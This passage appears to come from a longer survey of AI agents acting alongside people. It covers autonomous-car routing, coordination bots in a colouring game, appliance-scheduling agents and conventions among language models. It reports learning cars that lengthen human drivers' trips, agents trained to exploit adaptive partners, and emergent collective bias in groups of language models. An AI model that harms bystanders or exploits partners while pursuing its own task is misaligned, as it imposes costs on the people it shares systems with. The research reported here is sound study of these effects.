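In the three-road example without ties, a planner that moves first would keep all its cars on the main road. That road would then be too busy to attract many selfish drivers, so most of them would stay on the reserved road, and the average travel time would be 1.01 hours instead of 1.495. An altruist choosing on its own would take the detour, because it looks better for the group when the other drivers' routes are held fixed.

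A planner that knows the network can always send its cars along the routes they would have taken if they were selfish. The selfish drivers then have no reason to change their routes, so traffic is no worse than before. Whether the planner can do better depends on how many cars it controls. *Stackelberg thresholds in network routing games or the value of altruism* (Sharma and Williamson, 2009) studies the smallest share of cars the planner must control to improve traffic.

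A variation on the two-road example shows why a planner may need to control a minimum share of the cars before travel times improve. Suppose the wide road takes 0.6 hours instead of 1. If all drivers are selfish, 60% take the narrow road and 40% take the wide one, and everyone travels for 0.6 hours. If a planner controls 20% of the cars and sends them all to the wide road, selfish drivers take their places on the narrow road and travel times stay the same. The planner needs more than 40% of the cars to reduce traffic on the narrow road, and 70% to minimize average travel time.

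The share of compliant cars required is often lower in larger networks. *Traffic Optimization For a Mixture of Self-interested and Compliant Agents* (2017) reports that a planner who routes compliant cars before the other drivers choose needed to control between 13% and 53% of traffic to reach the lowest possible total travel time in the road networks tested. *Stackelberg Routing of Autonomous Cars in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks* (2022) gives a strategy for networks of any shape where delay increases linearly with traffic, and proves that it lowers the upper limit on how inefficient traffic can be. The improvement disappears as the share of automated cars approaches zero.

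Fleet operators may not be able to carry out such plans. A planner has to know how travel times depend on traffic and predict how everyone else will react, while an altruistic car needs to know only the current traffic and the delay it would add. Brown also notes that, according to Bonifaci and colleagues, no planner can guarantee a limit on the inefficiency if travel times can rise arbitrarily steeply, however small the fixed share of selfish drivers is.

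### Cars that learn their routes

All of these results describe traffic after everyone has settled on a route. Cars that use reinforcement learning first have to try different routes, which can disturb other drivers even if the cars' goals are harmless.

In *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions Can Harm Urban Traffic* (Psarou, Akman and colleagues, 2025), 22 simulated drivers make the same trip every day. Each can take a short road that has to give way at a junction or a longer one that has priority. The average trip lasts 53.1 seconds if everyone takes the short road and 65.9 seconds if everyone takes the longer one. Both outcomes are equilibria, so even in the slower one, no driver gains by switching alone.

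The researchers started from the better equilibrium and replaced some drivers with learning cars that minimised their own travel time. A single learning car quickly found the best route. Problems began with three to five, because each car was learning about traffic that the others kept changing. With ten learning cars, only two of seven standard algorithms found the best routes, and they needed far more than 1,000 simulated days. With the other five, the average trip for all cars took 67 to 72 seconds at the end of training, longer than in the worse equilibrium.

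These drivers kept to their routes while the cars learned. When Psarou and colleagues gave the drivers a 10% chance of switching to the other road, even the two successful algorithms moved traffic towards the worse equilibrium, and human drivers' trips averaged 74 seconds with one and 78 with the other. The cars thus affected which equilibrium emerged, though none of them aimed to. The experiment is very small, and random switching is a crude model of how people respond. Still, it suggests that training on real streets could lengthen people's trips, and the researchers doubt that current simulators are accurate enough to replace such training.

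*Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025) compared cars with different goals. It simulated 1,200 drivers in the Hungarian town of Csömör, each choosing among three routes. After 1,000 days, learning cars replaced 377 of the drivers. The cars learned for 3,000 days while the remaining drivers kept their habits, and then both groups adapted to each other for another 2,000 days. The table shows how average travel times changed from before the learning cars arrived.

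| What each learning car tries to do | Learning cars | Human drivers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise its own time | −4.6% | +0.7% | −1.0% |
| Minimise its own time and that of other learning cars | −4.3% | +0.7% | −0.9% |
| Minimise its own time and everyone's average | −4.2% | +0.7% | −0.9% |
| Minimise its own time and maximise that of human drivers | −4.6% | +0.8% | −0.9% |
| Minimise everyone's average | +23.1% | −0.3% | +7.1% |
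| Maximise the time of human drivers | +36.3% | +5.4% | +15.1% |

The fully altruistic cars made their own trips much longer, with almost no benefit to human drivers. This is probably a failure of learning more than an example of Brown's perverse equilibria, because the cars' only goal was to reduce average travel time, yet selfish cars reduced it more. Each altruistic car's reward was the average travel time of all traffic within about five minutes of its departure, which made the effect of its own route hard to detect. Akman and colleagues also found that these cars' rewards improved the least steadily during training.

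A more informative reward measures each car's effect separately. Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, repeated each simulated day without a particular car and compared the other vehicles' travel times with and without it. The car's reward was

−(own travel time) − β × (total delay caused to others)

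where β is the weight on other vehicles. Selfish cars have a β of 0, and the altruistic cars in the theory have a β of 1. The researchers tested the method on simulations of Ingolstadt in Germany, with 1,035 vehicles, and Provins in France, with 523. These are the changes in travel time in Ingolstadt when 40% of vehicles were learning cars:

| Weight on others (β) | Learning cars | Human drivers | Everyone |
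|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.7% | +1.7% | −0.5% |
| 0.1 | −3.8% | +1.1% | −0.9% |
| 0.2 | −2.5% | +1.0% | −0.4% |

A small weight on others reduced the harm to human drivers by about a third without slowing the learning cars. Larger weights helped human drivers slightly more, but slowed the learning cars and eventually traffic as a whole. A likely explanation is that the measured effect of one car on hundreds of others is noisy, so giving it a large weight makes learning harder. Selfish drivers taking over the freed space cannot explain the slowdown, because the simulated human drivers did not adapt to the learning cars. For the same reason, the experiment does not show how much of the benefit would remain if human drivers did adapt.

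Training every car in this way took more than four million additional simulations, so Psarou and colleagues tried giving the social reward only to the 10% of learning cars whose routes most influenced traffic. Those cars' trips became 0.2% longer than before the learning cars arrived, while the selfish learning cars' trips became 4.2% shorter. When the researchers picked the 10% at random, the two groups fared almost equally, with trips 3.5% shorter for the cars with the social reward and 3.8% shorter for the others, but human drivers benefited less.

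## Simple bots in networks of people solving a colouring problem

Simulated cars and drivers disrupted everyone else's trips when they tried out different routes. But a little random behaviour can help a group by freeing it from an arrangement that nobody has a reason to leave. Shirado and Christakis (2017), in *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, tested this with 4,000 people and very simple programs, or bots. The bots were the controlled agents, and the people were outsiders who shared their goal.

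### The colouring game

In each game, 20 players took positions in a network and chose green, orange or purple. The group's goal was for every player to have a different colour from all of their neighbours, the players directly linked to them. Players could change colour at any time, but they saw only their own colour and their neighbours'. They received a $2 fee and could earn a bonus of up to $3, which shrank until no neighbours shared a colour. If any still did after five minutes, nobody received a bonus.

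The researchers built a new network for each game by adding players one at a time and linking each newcomer to two others. Newcomers were more likely to be linked to players who already had many neighbours, so a few players ended up with far more than the rest. Each network had between 6 and 13,824 solutions, out of about 3.5 billion possible colourings.

### How a group gets stuck

A smaller example has four players in a row and two colours. Players change colour only if this reduces their own conflicts, except that player 2 sometimes moves at random.

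| Step | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Player 4 | Conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | green | orange | orange | green | 1 |
| Player 2 moves at random | green | green | orange | green | 1 |
| Player 1 responds | orange | green | orange | green | 0 |
| Player 2 moves at random again | orange | orange | orange | green | 2 |
| Player 1 responds | green | orange | orange | green | 1 |

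At the start, players 2 and 3 are both orange. If player 2 turned green, it would no longer conflict with player 3 but would conflict with player 1. Player 3 is in the same position, and players 1 and 4 have no conflicts. Nobody has a reason to change colour, so the group is stuck.

Player 2's random move passes the conflict to player 1 without reducing the number of conflicts. Player 1 has no other neighbour and can resolve it by turning orange. In a larger network, other players may still have conflicts, so these four have to keep their colours while the rest finish. If player 2 moves at random again too soon, player 1's sensible response brings back the original deadlock.

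With three colours, a player with only two neighbours can always find a free colour. Two players can therefore get stuck in a conflict only if each has at least three neighbours, which is one reason to expect well-connected players to matter most.

### Nine kinds of bot

Shirado and Christakis ran 30 games with 20 people each. In another 180 games, they replaced three of the 20 people with bots, which held the share of bots at 15%. They did not tell participants about the bots.

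Each bot made a decision every 1.5 seconds, roughly a person's reaction time. It switched to the colour least common among its neighbours, unless it already had such a colour. Some bots always followed this rule, while others picked one of the three colours at random in 10% or 30% of their decisions. The researchers put the bots in the positions with the most neighbours, in those with the fewest, or in random positions. They ran 20 games for each of the nine combinations of randomness and position.

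In a final 20 games, the three best-connected positions had no player and kept fixed colours from a known solution. A designer can do this only with knowledge of the whole network, whereas the bots used only their neighbours' colours. The paper's supplement gives the results:

| Three positions held by | Randomness | Games solved | Median time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 67% | 232 |
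| Bots in random positions | 0% | 45% | 300 |
| Bots in random positions | 10% | 55% | 269 |
| Bots in random positions | 30% | 50% | 297 |
| Bots with the most neighbours | 0% | 60% | 171 |
| Bots with the most neighbours | 10% | 85% | 103 |
| Bots with the most neighbours | 30% | 50% | 298 |
| Bots with the fewest neighbours | 0% | 50% | 267 |
| Bots with the fewest neighbours | 10% | 65% | 159 |
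| Bots with the fewest neighbours | 30% | 70% | 71 |
| Fixed colours, most neighbours | – | 90% | 133 |

Unsolved games count as 300 seconds. Only the well-connected bots with 10% randomness made groups significantly faster than people alone. They cut the median time by 56%, and groups with them solved 17 of 20 games. In seven of the nine combinations, groups with bots solved a smaller share of games than people alone, although none of these groups was significantly slower.

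If the well-connected 10% bots had no effect, a difference in times as large as theirs would arise by chance about 1.5% of the time. Across nine independent comparisons, the chance of at least one result this strong would be about 13%. In a test that accounted for the number of solutions in each network, the figure for the single comparison fell to 0.5%, so luck is an unlikely but possible explanation. These bots helped most in networks with few solutions.

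The failure of the well-connected 30% bots fits the small example. A random pick leaves a bot's colour unchanged a third of the time, so bots change colour at random in 6.7% of decisions at the 10% setting and 20% at the 30% setting. Suppose the other players need six seconds without a random change to finish. Three bots make 12 decisions in that time, and the chance that none of these is a random change is 44% at the 10% setting and 7% at the 30% setting.

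Bots with few neighbours disturb fewer people, so they may be able to behave more randomly without doing harm. Groups with these bots at 30% randomness had the shortest median time of all, but they failed to solve six of 20 games and were not significantly faster overall than groups of people alone.

### Changes in people's own play

Bots can help directly by making a move that frees a neighbour, but they also changed how people played. Without bots, people who already had the best colour available to them switched to a worse one at about 4% of opportunities. The odds of such a switch rose by about 20% for each neighbouring bot with 10% randomness. People at the edge of the network became more consistent. Deadlocks took up less time, even between pairs of people who had no link to a bot.

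When well-connected bots made no random moves, people also became more predictable and deadlocks lasted longer. With bots that made 30% of their moves at random, even people at the edge of the network became erratic. The researchers randomly assigned players to game types, so the bots probably caused these changes. But the experiment doesn't show how much of the faster solution came from people's play and how much from the bots' own moves.

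In another 20 games with 340 new participants, the researchers labelled the well-connected 10% bots as bots. The typical solution time was 153 seconds, compared with 103 seconds on the same networks without labels. The difference was not statistically significant, but 20 games are too few to rule out a real slowdown. One participant trusted the bots to know what they were doing and concentrated on the other people. Another kept changing colour to give the bots more options.

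Everyone earned more when their group finished sooner, so the bots did not help some people at others' expense. But the more randomly the bots behaved, the less satisfied people were with their neighbours, and they preferred the bots with no randomness to the ones that helped most.

### Driving assistance and taking turns

The colouring bots left every person in charge of their own choices, but automation took over part of the decision in *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis, 2023). Online participants drove palm-sized robot cars towards each other on a single-lane road. The faster they reached the other end, the more they earned, up to $1.50 per round. Leaving the road to let the other car pass cut their speed by 75%, and a crash meant neither driver earned anything that round. Each pair played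 ten rounds.

Suppose a clear run is worth 10 and swerving reduces that by 4. A driver does better to go straight if the other will swerve (10 instead of 6) and to swerve if the other will go straight (6 instead of 0). Over many rounds, a pair can average 8 each by taking turns to swerve.

Now suppose both cars steer themselves off the road at the last moment, at a cost of 3. If both drivers go straight, each gets 7. Going straight is now better whatever the other driver does, although both would still earn more by taking turns. Automatic braking only stops the car and leaves the drivers to decide who gives way.

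The researchers compared these systems in 120 pairs. In half of the pairs, the drivers could send each other two messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!". The table shows the share of rounds in which drivers were taking turns.

| Assistance in both cars | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Automatic braking | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Automatic steering | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 5.3% | 5.3% |

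With automatic steering, drivers approached faster and rarely managed to exchange messages. Changed incentives probably don't fully explain this. In cars with both systems, automatic steering delayed drivers more than swerving by hand, so they again had a reason to take turns, but messages no longer helped them do so. Shirado and colleagues suggest that people stopped seeing the road as a shared problem.

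The loss was social rather than financial, since drivers in pairs with messages earned an average of 65 cents per round with automatic steering and 56 cents without assistance. People with automatic steering also earned more than those who successfully took turns while steering by hand, so the simple payoffs above leave out some of the benefit of driving fast without fear of a crash.

In another 15 pairs, the researchers switched automatic steering off after five rounds. The drivers did not become significantly more willing to give way in the remaining five. This suggests that the habit persisted, but the test was small and brief.

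The same pattern appeared in Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues (2025), *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism*, which compared miniature and virtual cars in 120 pairs of participants. No pair with automatic steering took turns, with or without messages. The two studies share a research group and a source of participants, so this is not an independent replication.

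### Language models in the same kind of network

Nobody seems to have published a replication of the colouring experiment with people. Jones, Pauls and Fu (2021), in *Random choices facilitate solutions to collective network coloring problems by artificial agents*, simulated networks containing only bots and found that the benefit of randomness depends on which part of an agent's decision is random and on the population.

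Researchers have also given colouring problems to groups of language models. In *AgentsNet*, Grötschla, Müller and colleagues (2025) let agents exchange messages with their neighbours for several rounds before choosing a colour. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved 62% of networks with up to 16 agents. This task is easier in one respect, because the number of colours was always one more than the largest number of neighbours any agent had, so every agent could find a free colour. In *Symbolic Guidance for LLM Agents in Distributed Multiagent Coordination*, Rachmut, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added a harder version with only three colours. Across this and other network problems, agents did better when the researchers gave them part of a standard algorithm than when they had to devise their own method.

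Identical agents can also get stuck by all changing colour at the same time. In *LoopBench* (Parsaee, Talebirad and colleagues, 2025), agents in a ring chose between two colours without sending messages. If they all start with the same colour and all switch to avoid a conflict, they conflict again, and this can go on forever. Agents using OpenAI's o3 broke the loop by sometimes waiting a turn. On a scale where 100 means the best possible colouring throughout, they scored between 58 and 73. A simple program that reconsidered its colour with 30% probability each round scored between 75 and 83, although o3 was better at keeping a good colouring once it had found one.

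In a smaller test, GPT-5.1 proposed that the agent with the lowest identification number should switch while the others stayed. This rule avoids needless random moves, but it works only if the other agents follow it. The bots in Shirado and Christakis's experiment needed no such agreement, so randomness is more useful with partners who have not agreed on a rule. None of these language-model experiments included people, so they did not test whether more capable agents would improve human play as the simple bots did.

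### Beyond colouring

Colouring resembles problems in which neighbours must avoid making the same choice. An earlier version of Jones and colleagues' paper gives the examples of assigning radio frequencies and scheduling classes that share rooms. In the experiment, however, players could change colour without penalty, while moving a class at random would inconvenience its students. Shirado and Christakis also tested only fixed networks of 20 players and never varied the number of bots, so their results don't show what share of bots a larger group would need.

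A more basic limit is that players earned a bonus only when the whole network was solved, so they lost nothing by temporarily accepting a conflict of their own. *Occasional errors can benefit coordination* (Gächter, 2017), a commentary on the experiment, points out that people in supply chains and large organisations also have local incentives, which may make them unwilling to accept such conflicts. Occasional mistakes also do not help in the stag hunt, where they tend to leave players hunting hare.

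Groups that need to agree on one choice can also get stuck. Jones and Winkeler (2026), in *Counting Strict Gridlock on Graphs*, study networks in which everyone matches most of their neighbours but the group remains divided. Suppose there are two groups of four friends, one all red and the other all blue, with a single friendship between the groups. If one red member turns blue, at least half of each remaining red member's friends are still red, so nobody else has a clear reason to follow. The other red members have a reason to follow only if a second one turns blue before the first turns back. This group therefore needs two random moves in quick succession, whereas the row of four players needed only one.

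Social dilemmas may call for a different kind of bot. In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020), 1,024 people played a game in which each could gain by leaving others to contribute. Bots that influenced who was linked to whom raised cooperation from 60.4% at the start to 79.4% at the end, and did better than the other types of bot the researchers tried.

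## Appliances that take turns in a partly automated energy market

The people in the colouring experiment earned their bonus as a group, but households that share an electricity supply pay separate bills. If the price rises with demand, each household would like to run its appliances at a convenient time while the others run theirs at other times. In *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets*, Perera, de Nijs and Garcia (2026) study whether software agents that schedule appliances can get households to take turns, and who benefits if only some households use them.

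The potential savings are large. In a simulation of six households based on Australian data, each agent learned to reduce only its own household's costs. The highest daily total cost in the test period was more than double the highest daily total cost under the best possible schedule.

### Two households with one appliance each

In the paper's simplest example, two households each want to start a 5-kilowatt appliance in hour 2 and run it for ten hours. Electricity costs $5 per kilowatt-hour if one appliance is running and $10 if both are. Each hour of delay causes $30 of inconvenience.

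If a household delays its appliance by one hour, it saves $25 on electricity, which is not enough to make up for the inconvenience. But the other household also saves $25, and their combined savings would outweigh the inconvenience. The table shows what a household pays if it keeps to its preferred time or moves by ten hours, which is enough to avoid any overlap.

| A household's choice | Other household stays | Other household moves |
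|---|---|---|
| Stay | $500 | $250 |
| Move | $550 | $800 |

Each household pays less by staying, whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to stay, at a total cost of $1,000. If only one moves, the total is $800. Households that took turns moving would each pay $250 one day and $550 the next, an average of $400 instead of $500.

This is a social dilemma in which the households have to coordinate on whose turn it is, as well as be willing to cooperate. If both move, they crowd together again at a worse time.

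Perera and colleagues simplify the costs by subtracting the $250 that each household pays regardless and setting the extra cost of crowding to 1. If one household moves and the other stays, the one that moves pays 1 + *p* and the other pays 0. If both move, each pays 2 + *p*. In the dollar example *p* is 0.2, and the main experiments use 0.5. The dilemma exists whenever *p* is between 0 and 1.

### When taking turns is an equilibrium

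Households face this choice repeatedly, so one that moves today can expect something in return tomorrow. The model assumes that after each round, the game continues with probability δ. It focuses on three strategies:

- *Always stay.*
- *Reciprocate.* Stay in the first round, then copy the other household's last choice.
- *Yield first.* Move in the first round, then copy the other household's last choice.

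A household that reciprocates and one that yields first will alternate for as long as the game lasts. Two households that both yield first will keep moving together and pay 2 + *p* every round, the worst possible result. A designer therefore cannot have every household yield first.

Since the game may end at any time, earlier rounds count more, and yielding second is better. The average cost per round is (1 + *p*)/(1 + δ) for the household that yields first and δ times as much for the other. Crowding costs 1 per round, so taking turns is an equilibrium if *p* is less than δ.

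An equilibrium can exist but be hard to reach. Suppose *p* is 0.5 and δ is 0.51. A household that yields first pays 0.993 if its partner reciprocates and 1.245 if its partner always stays. Yielding first is worthwhile only if at least 97% of partners reciprocate, compared with 75% in the stag hunt. The partner also has little reason to reciprocate, because doing so only lowers its cost from 0.51 to 0.507. When δ is 0.95, the threshold for yielding first falls to about 10%.

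### Coordinating through a common signal

Two households can take turns without exchanging messages by following a signal they can both see, such as the date. One could take its turn on odd days and the other on even days. Game theorists call this arrangement a *correlated equilibrium* if neither household gains by departing from the choice the signal assigns it. The signal can also be private, with each participant receiving its own recommendation.

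Cigler and Faltings (2014), in *Decentralized Anti-coordination Through Multi-agent Learning*, illustrate this with two devices that share a radio channel. A device gains 1 if it transmits alone and 0 if it stays quiet. Suppose each loses 1 if both transmit. If each device transmits at random half of the time, they gain nothing on average. If a coin toss decides who transmits, each gains 0.5 on average. The device that loses the toss has no reason to transmit, since it would only cause a collision.

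The signal can be meaningless, such as a digit in a stock price, as long as everyone observes it. In Cigler and Faltings's method, each device learns what to do for each value of the signal separately. After a collision, it sometimes gives up the channel for that value. With more possible values, the devices tend to share the channel more equally.

In *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal*, Danassis, Erden and Faltings (2021) gave learning agents in a simulated fishery a shared signal, a repeating sequence of arbitrary numbers. The agents could not see the fish stock or one another's catches, but they could learn to fish in turns or let the stock recover. Their combined earnings rose by an average of 258% across the conditions tested. All the agents were learning with the same signal, so the experiment does not show whether outsiders would cooperate too.

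A signal alone is not enough to make appliances take turns, because a household whose turn it is to move would save $50 that day by staying. Taking turns therefore cannot be a correlated equilibrium in a game that lasts only one day. Over many days, the date can determine whose turn it is, but households will go along only if they value the turns they will get later.

A common signal can also make crowding worse if everyone responds in the same way. Bailey, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Electric Vehicles and the Energy Transition*, tested this with the owners of 202 electric cars in Alberta, Canada. One group received a small reward for charging at home during off-peak hours, a second let a central program schedule their charging, and a third received no incentive. The researchers assigned the cars to imaginary groups of ten that shared a transformer, the equipment that supplies several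 homes, and calculated how far demand would exceed the transformer's capacity.

The off-peak reward reduced peak overloads by about 70%, but increased overloads by 133% in off-peak hours, when many cars charged together. Central scheduling reduced peak overloads by 66% without a similar increase at other times. Drivers overrode the schedule less than 1% of the time. However, 20 of the 70 cars in that group left the experiment, nearly half because of a password problem.

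### Training agents to alternate

Perera and colleagues' agents use total demand and prices as their common signal. These help an agent detect when cooperation is working, but they do not assign turns. The training program rewards the agent when cooperation works.

The program calculates how much the agent could have saved by acting selfishly. In the dollar example, this is $50 for a household that moves while the other stays. The agent receives a bonus if it gave up such savings and both its own costs and the population's are below their recent averages. The bonus affects only what the agent learns, not the household's bill.

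The researchers tested which strategies would spread by simulating two populations whose members play against each other. A strategy becomes more common if it costs less than its population's average. They ran 1,000 simulations per setting, with different starting mixtures of strategies, and described the results in words, without percentages.

With *p* at 0.5 and no bonus, households mostly ended up crowding together when δ was 0.51, while taking turns was more common when δ was 0.95. When both populations had the bonus, households converged on taking turns at either value of δ, and costs were about 25% lower than with crowding.

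This is unsurprising given the size of the bonus. At a δ of 0.51, it is worth 49 units per round in the agent's calculations, while crowding reduces the payoff by only 1. The share of partners who must reciprocate for yielding first to be attractive falls from 97% to about 0.5%.

In a separate experiment, agents used reinforcement learning to schedule appliances over two-day periods. Two agents with one appliance each learned to take turns when they received the bonus. With two appliances each, there were two equilibria, and agents with the bonus reached the better one more often than agents without it.

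### Costs for adopters and non-adopters

To test partial adoption, Perera and colleagues gave the bonus only to the adopters, the households with controlled agents. The non-adopters are outsiders who adjust to their own costs. The researchers report that both groups paid less than they would have by crowding together, and conclude that adopters are "not structurally penalized".

However, agents trained with the bonus were more likely to yield first, which gave non-adopters an advantage when δ was low. The cost formulas show how large this advantage can be. The table assumes that *p* is 0.5, the households take turns and a lone adopter always yields first.

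| δ | Adopter | Non-adopter | Average if both adopt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.75 |

At a δ of 0.51, the first household to adopt saves less than 1% compared with crowding, so it has almost no reason to adopt. The non-adopter saves 49%. If it adopts too, each household is equally likely to yield first, which raises the second adopter's expected cost from 0.51 to 0.75 and gives it a good reason not to adopt. At a δ of 0.95, both households save about a quarter whether one or both adopt, so this problem almost disappears.

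The claim that the first adopter does not lose also depends on the other household learning to reciprocate. If that household always stays, the adopter yields once and then goes back to staying, which limits its loss to 0.5.

Even universal adoption can leave some households worse off. Perera and colleagues report that two populations with the bonus take turns even when δ is very low. At a δ of 0.25, the household that yields first would pay 1.2, more than the cost of crowding, while the other would pay 0.3. Their average is still 0.75, which does not show that the bonus has taught one agent to act against its own household's interests.

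The experiment covered only the cases where neither population, one or both had controlled agents, so it does not show what would happen if, say, 10% of a neighbourhood's households had them. Reciprocating is also harder with more than two households, because total demand does not show who moved.

*Theoretical and Practical Foundations of Large-Scale Agent-Based Micro-Storage...* (Vytelingum, Voice and colleagues, 2011) simulated British households whose agents charge a home battery when electricity is cheap and use it when electricity is expensive. The first adopters saved almost 14% on their bills, not counting the price of the battery. As more households adopted, electricity prices evened out, so adopters saved less and non-adopters saved more. Both saved about 9% when 48% of households had batteries, and beyond that point non-adopters saved more than adopters.

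Early adopters did best in this case because they profited from price differences without giving up a convenient time. But if batteries cost £200 per kilowatt-hour of storage plus £200 for installation, adoption would stop at 23% of households, and at £600 per kilowatt-hour it would stop at 10%.

Vytelingum and colleagues also tested a population in which every household had a battery but only some agents followed the designer's method of changing their charging plans gradually. The others switched every day to the best plan for current prices. Demand stayed fairly even until more than 60% of agents did this. When all of them did, they charged in the same cheap hours and created large new peaks.

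### Learning agents and partners that do not adapt

The non-adopters in Perera and colleagues' model change their behaviour as they learn which choices benefit them. Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026), in *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, also included players that never learn. Their "humans" are computer models based on prospect theory, a description of human decisions in which losses weigh more heavily than equal gains.

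The Learning Human adjusts its choices with experience, as the ordinary AI agent does. The Aware Human knows the payoffs from the start and assumes that its partner will give the best possible reply to whatever it does. It makes the choice that is best for itself under that assumption, and keeps making it even if the partner responds differently.

In the *battle of the sexes* game, two players want to go to an event together, but one prefers opera and the other football. If they go together, the player who prefers that event gets 3 and the other gets 2. If they go separately, both get nothing. When players had no memory of earlier rounds, the Aware Human got its preferred event against every learning partner, because the learners found that they did better by going along. But when two Aware Humans played each other, each insisted on its own event and both got nothing.

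The same stubbornness helped both players in a stag hunt. In this version, Stag is the better choice if more than half of partners choose it. The Aware Human chose Stag because it expected its partner to follow, and the learning partners did. Two AI agents without memory settled on Hare. When they could remember the last two rounds, they chose each option about half the time.

Other agents can also learn to exploit a partner that adapts. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) reports that agents trained against such a partner in a repeated prisoner's dilemma learned to take a larger share of the reward. When two of these agents played together, their attempts to exploit each other pushed both towards cooperation.

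Whether a stubborn player can keep its advantage depends on what its partner loses by refusing to give way. On the radio channel, a collision is worse than staying quiet, so Cigler and Faltings warn that a "bully" could keep transmitting while everyone else gives up. A household that always runs its appliance at the preferred time has less power over its neighbour, because giving way costs the neighbour $550 a day and crowding costs $500. A neighbour that follows prices will therefore stop giving way.

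## People and language models forming shared conventions

A household that delayed running its appliance paid more that day than a neighbour that did not. Agreeing on a name or a phrase requires less sacrifice, because any choice works as long as everyone makes the same one. But a group still has to settle on one option, and members who rarely change their wording can strongly influence which one it picks. Researchers have studied this process in groups of people, in groups of language models and, more recently, in mixed groups.

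### The naming game

The standard model of how conventions form is the *naming game*, in which randomly paired players try to use the same name for an object and adjust after each meeting. These names emerge while the players interact, unlike the private codes that Hanabi agents learn in training.

Baronchelli, Felici and colleagues (2006), in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, gave each simulated player an initially empty list of names. In each meeting, one player speaks and another listens. The speaker uses a name from their list, or invents one if the list is empty. If the listener knows that name, both players delete every other name from their lists. If not, the listener adds it.

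Here is how four players might reach agreement:

| Meeting | Name used | Match? | Ana's list | Ben's list | Cara's list | Dev's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana to Ben | blick | No | blick | blick | – | – |
| Cara to Dev | dax | No | blick | blick | dax | dax |
| Ben to Cara | blick | No | blick | blick | dax, blick | dax |
| Cara to Ana | blick | Yes | blick | blick | blick | dax |
| Ana to Dev | blick | No | blick | blick | blick | dax, blick |
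| Dev to Ben | blick | Yes | blick | blick | blick | blick |

In the fourth meeting, Cara could just as well have said "dax". Ana would then have added it to her list, and the group might have ended up with "dax". Once everyone knows only "blick", nobody can introduce another name under the rules.

In simulations with 1,000 players, about 500 different names are in use at the peak, and the players then reach agreement suddenly. The number of meetings needed for agreement grows roughly as the population size to the power of 3/2. A population 100 times as large therefore needs about 1,000 times as many meetings, or ten times as many per player.

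### Committed minorities

Once a group has settled on a name for something, a member who uses a different one usually fails to match the others. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested whether a few members who keep using a different name can overturn the group's convention. They put 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, random pairs saw a picture of a face, and each person typed a name for it. They gained money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't.

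Every group soon agreed on a name. The researchers then added a *committed minority*, whose members always used a new name whatever their partners did. According to *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024), these members were computer bots.

In the five groups where the minority made up less than 25%, only 6% of the other members were using the new name at the end. In the five groups with a larger minority, most of the others adopted it, and everyone did in the group where the minority was 31%. In one comparison, adding a single committed member was enough for the minority to succeed where it had otherwise failed.

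A quarter of the group can be enough to establish a new name because people judge from a small sample. In Centola and colleagues' model, people use whichever name has worked out better in about their last 12 meetings. The chance that the new name comes up in at least seven of 12 meetings is 1.4% if 25% of partners use it, but about 20 times lower, 0.07%, if 15% do. Each person who switches makes the new name more common, so others become more likely to follow. When switches are rare, people switch back before anyone joins them.

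Centola and colleagues warn that the 25% threshold is not universal. Their model predicts a higher threshold for people with longer memories, and their participants had no reason beyond money to keep the old name. Baronchelli's *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017) gives a threshold of about 10% for the naming game with two names, and 10 to 40% if members differ in how committed they are.

### Conventions among language models

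Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran a similar game with 24 copies of one language model. In each meeting, two agents simultaneously chose one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The prompt listed an agent's last five meetings but did not mention a wider group. Groups of Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents each agreed on a letter within about 15 rounds, while groups of the older Llama 2 took longer.

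Some letters became the convention much more often than others, even with models that showed no preference when tested alone. To find out why, the researchers reduced the choice to Q and M and recorded how Llama 3.1 responded to different histories. In its first meeting, an agent chose M 50.8% of the time, not significantly different from half. After that, it nearly always repeated its letter if the last meeting was a match and switched to its partner's letter if it was a mismatch, and neither habit favours Q or M overall.

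The bias appears in the third meeting. The table shows how often an agent chose the letter that its last partner had used:

| First two meetings | If that letter was M | If that letter was Q |
|---|---|---|
| Two mismatches | 84.8% | 45.1% |
| A match, then a mismatch | 93.6% | 84.1% |
| A mismatch, then a match | 100% | 99.6% |
| Two matches | 99.9% | 98.9% |

An unbiased agent would have the same figures in both columns. If all these histories are equally likely, agents choose M 56.3% of the time in the third meeting. They then encounter M and match on it more often, so its lead keeps growing. A designer who tested one agent without a history would not have detected this bias.

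Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) found in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* that interaction can also strengthen or reverse an individual agent's preference. Four models had nearly identical individual preferences between "her" and "his", but groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her", and groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents on "his". Larger groups were more predictable. Above a certain size, which ranged from two agents to about 10,000 depending on the model and the words, every group that reached agreement chose the same word.

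These biases affect how well a convention withstands a committed minority. Ashery and colleagues found that the minority had to make up between 2% and 67% of the population to replace a letter, depending on the model and the letter. Llama 3.1 agents abandoned their less favoured letter even without any committed agents.

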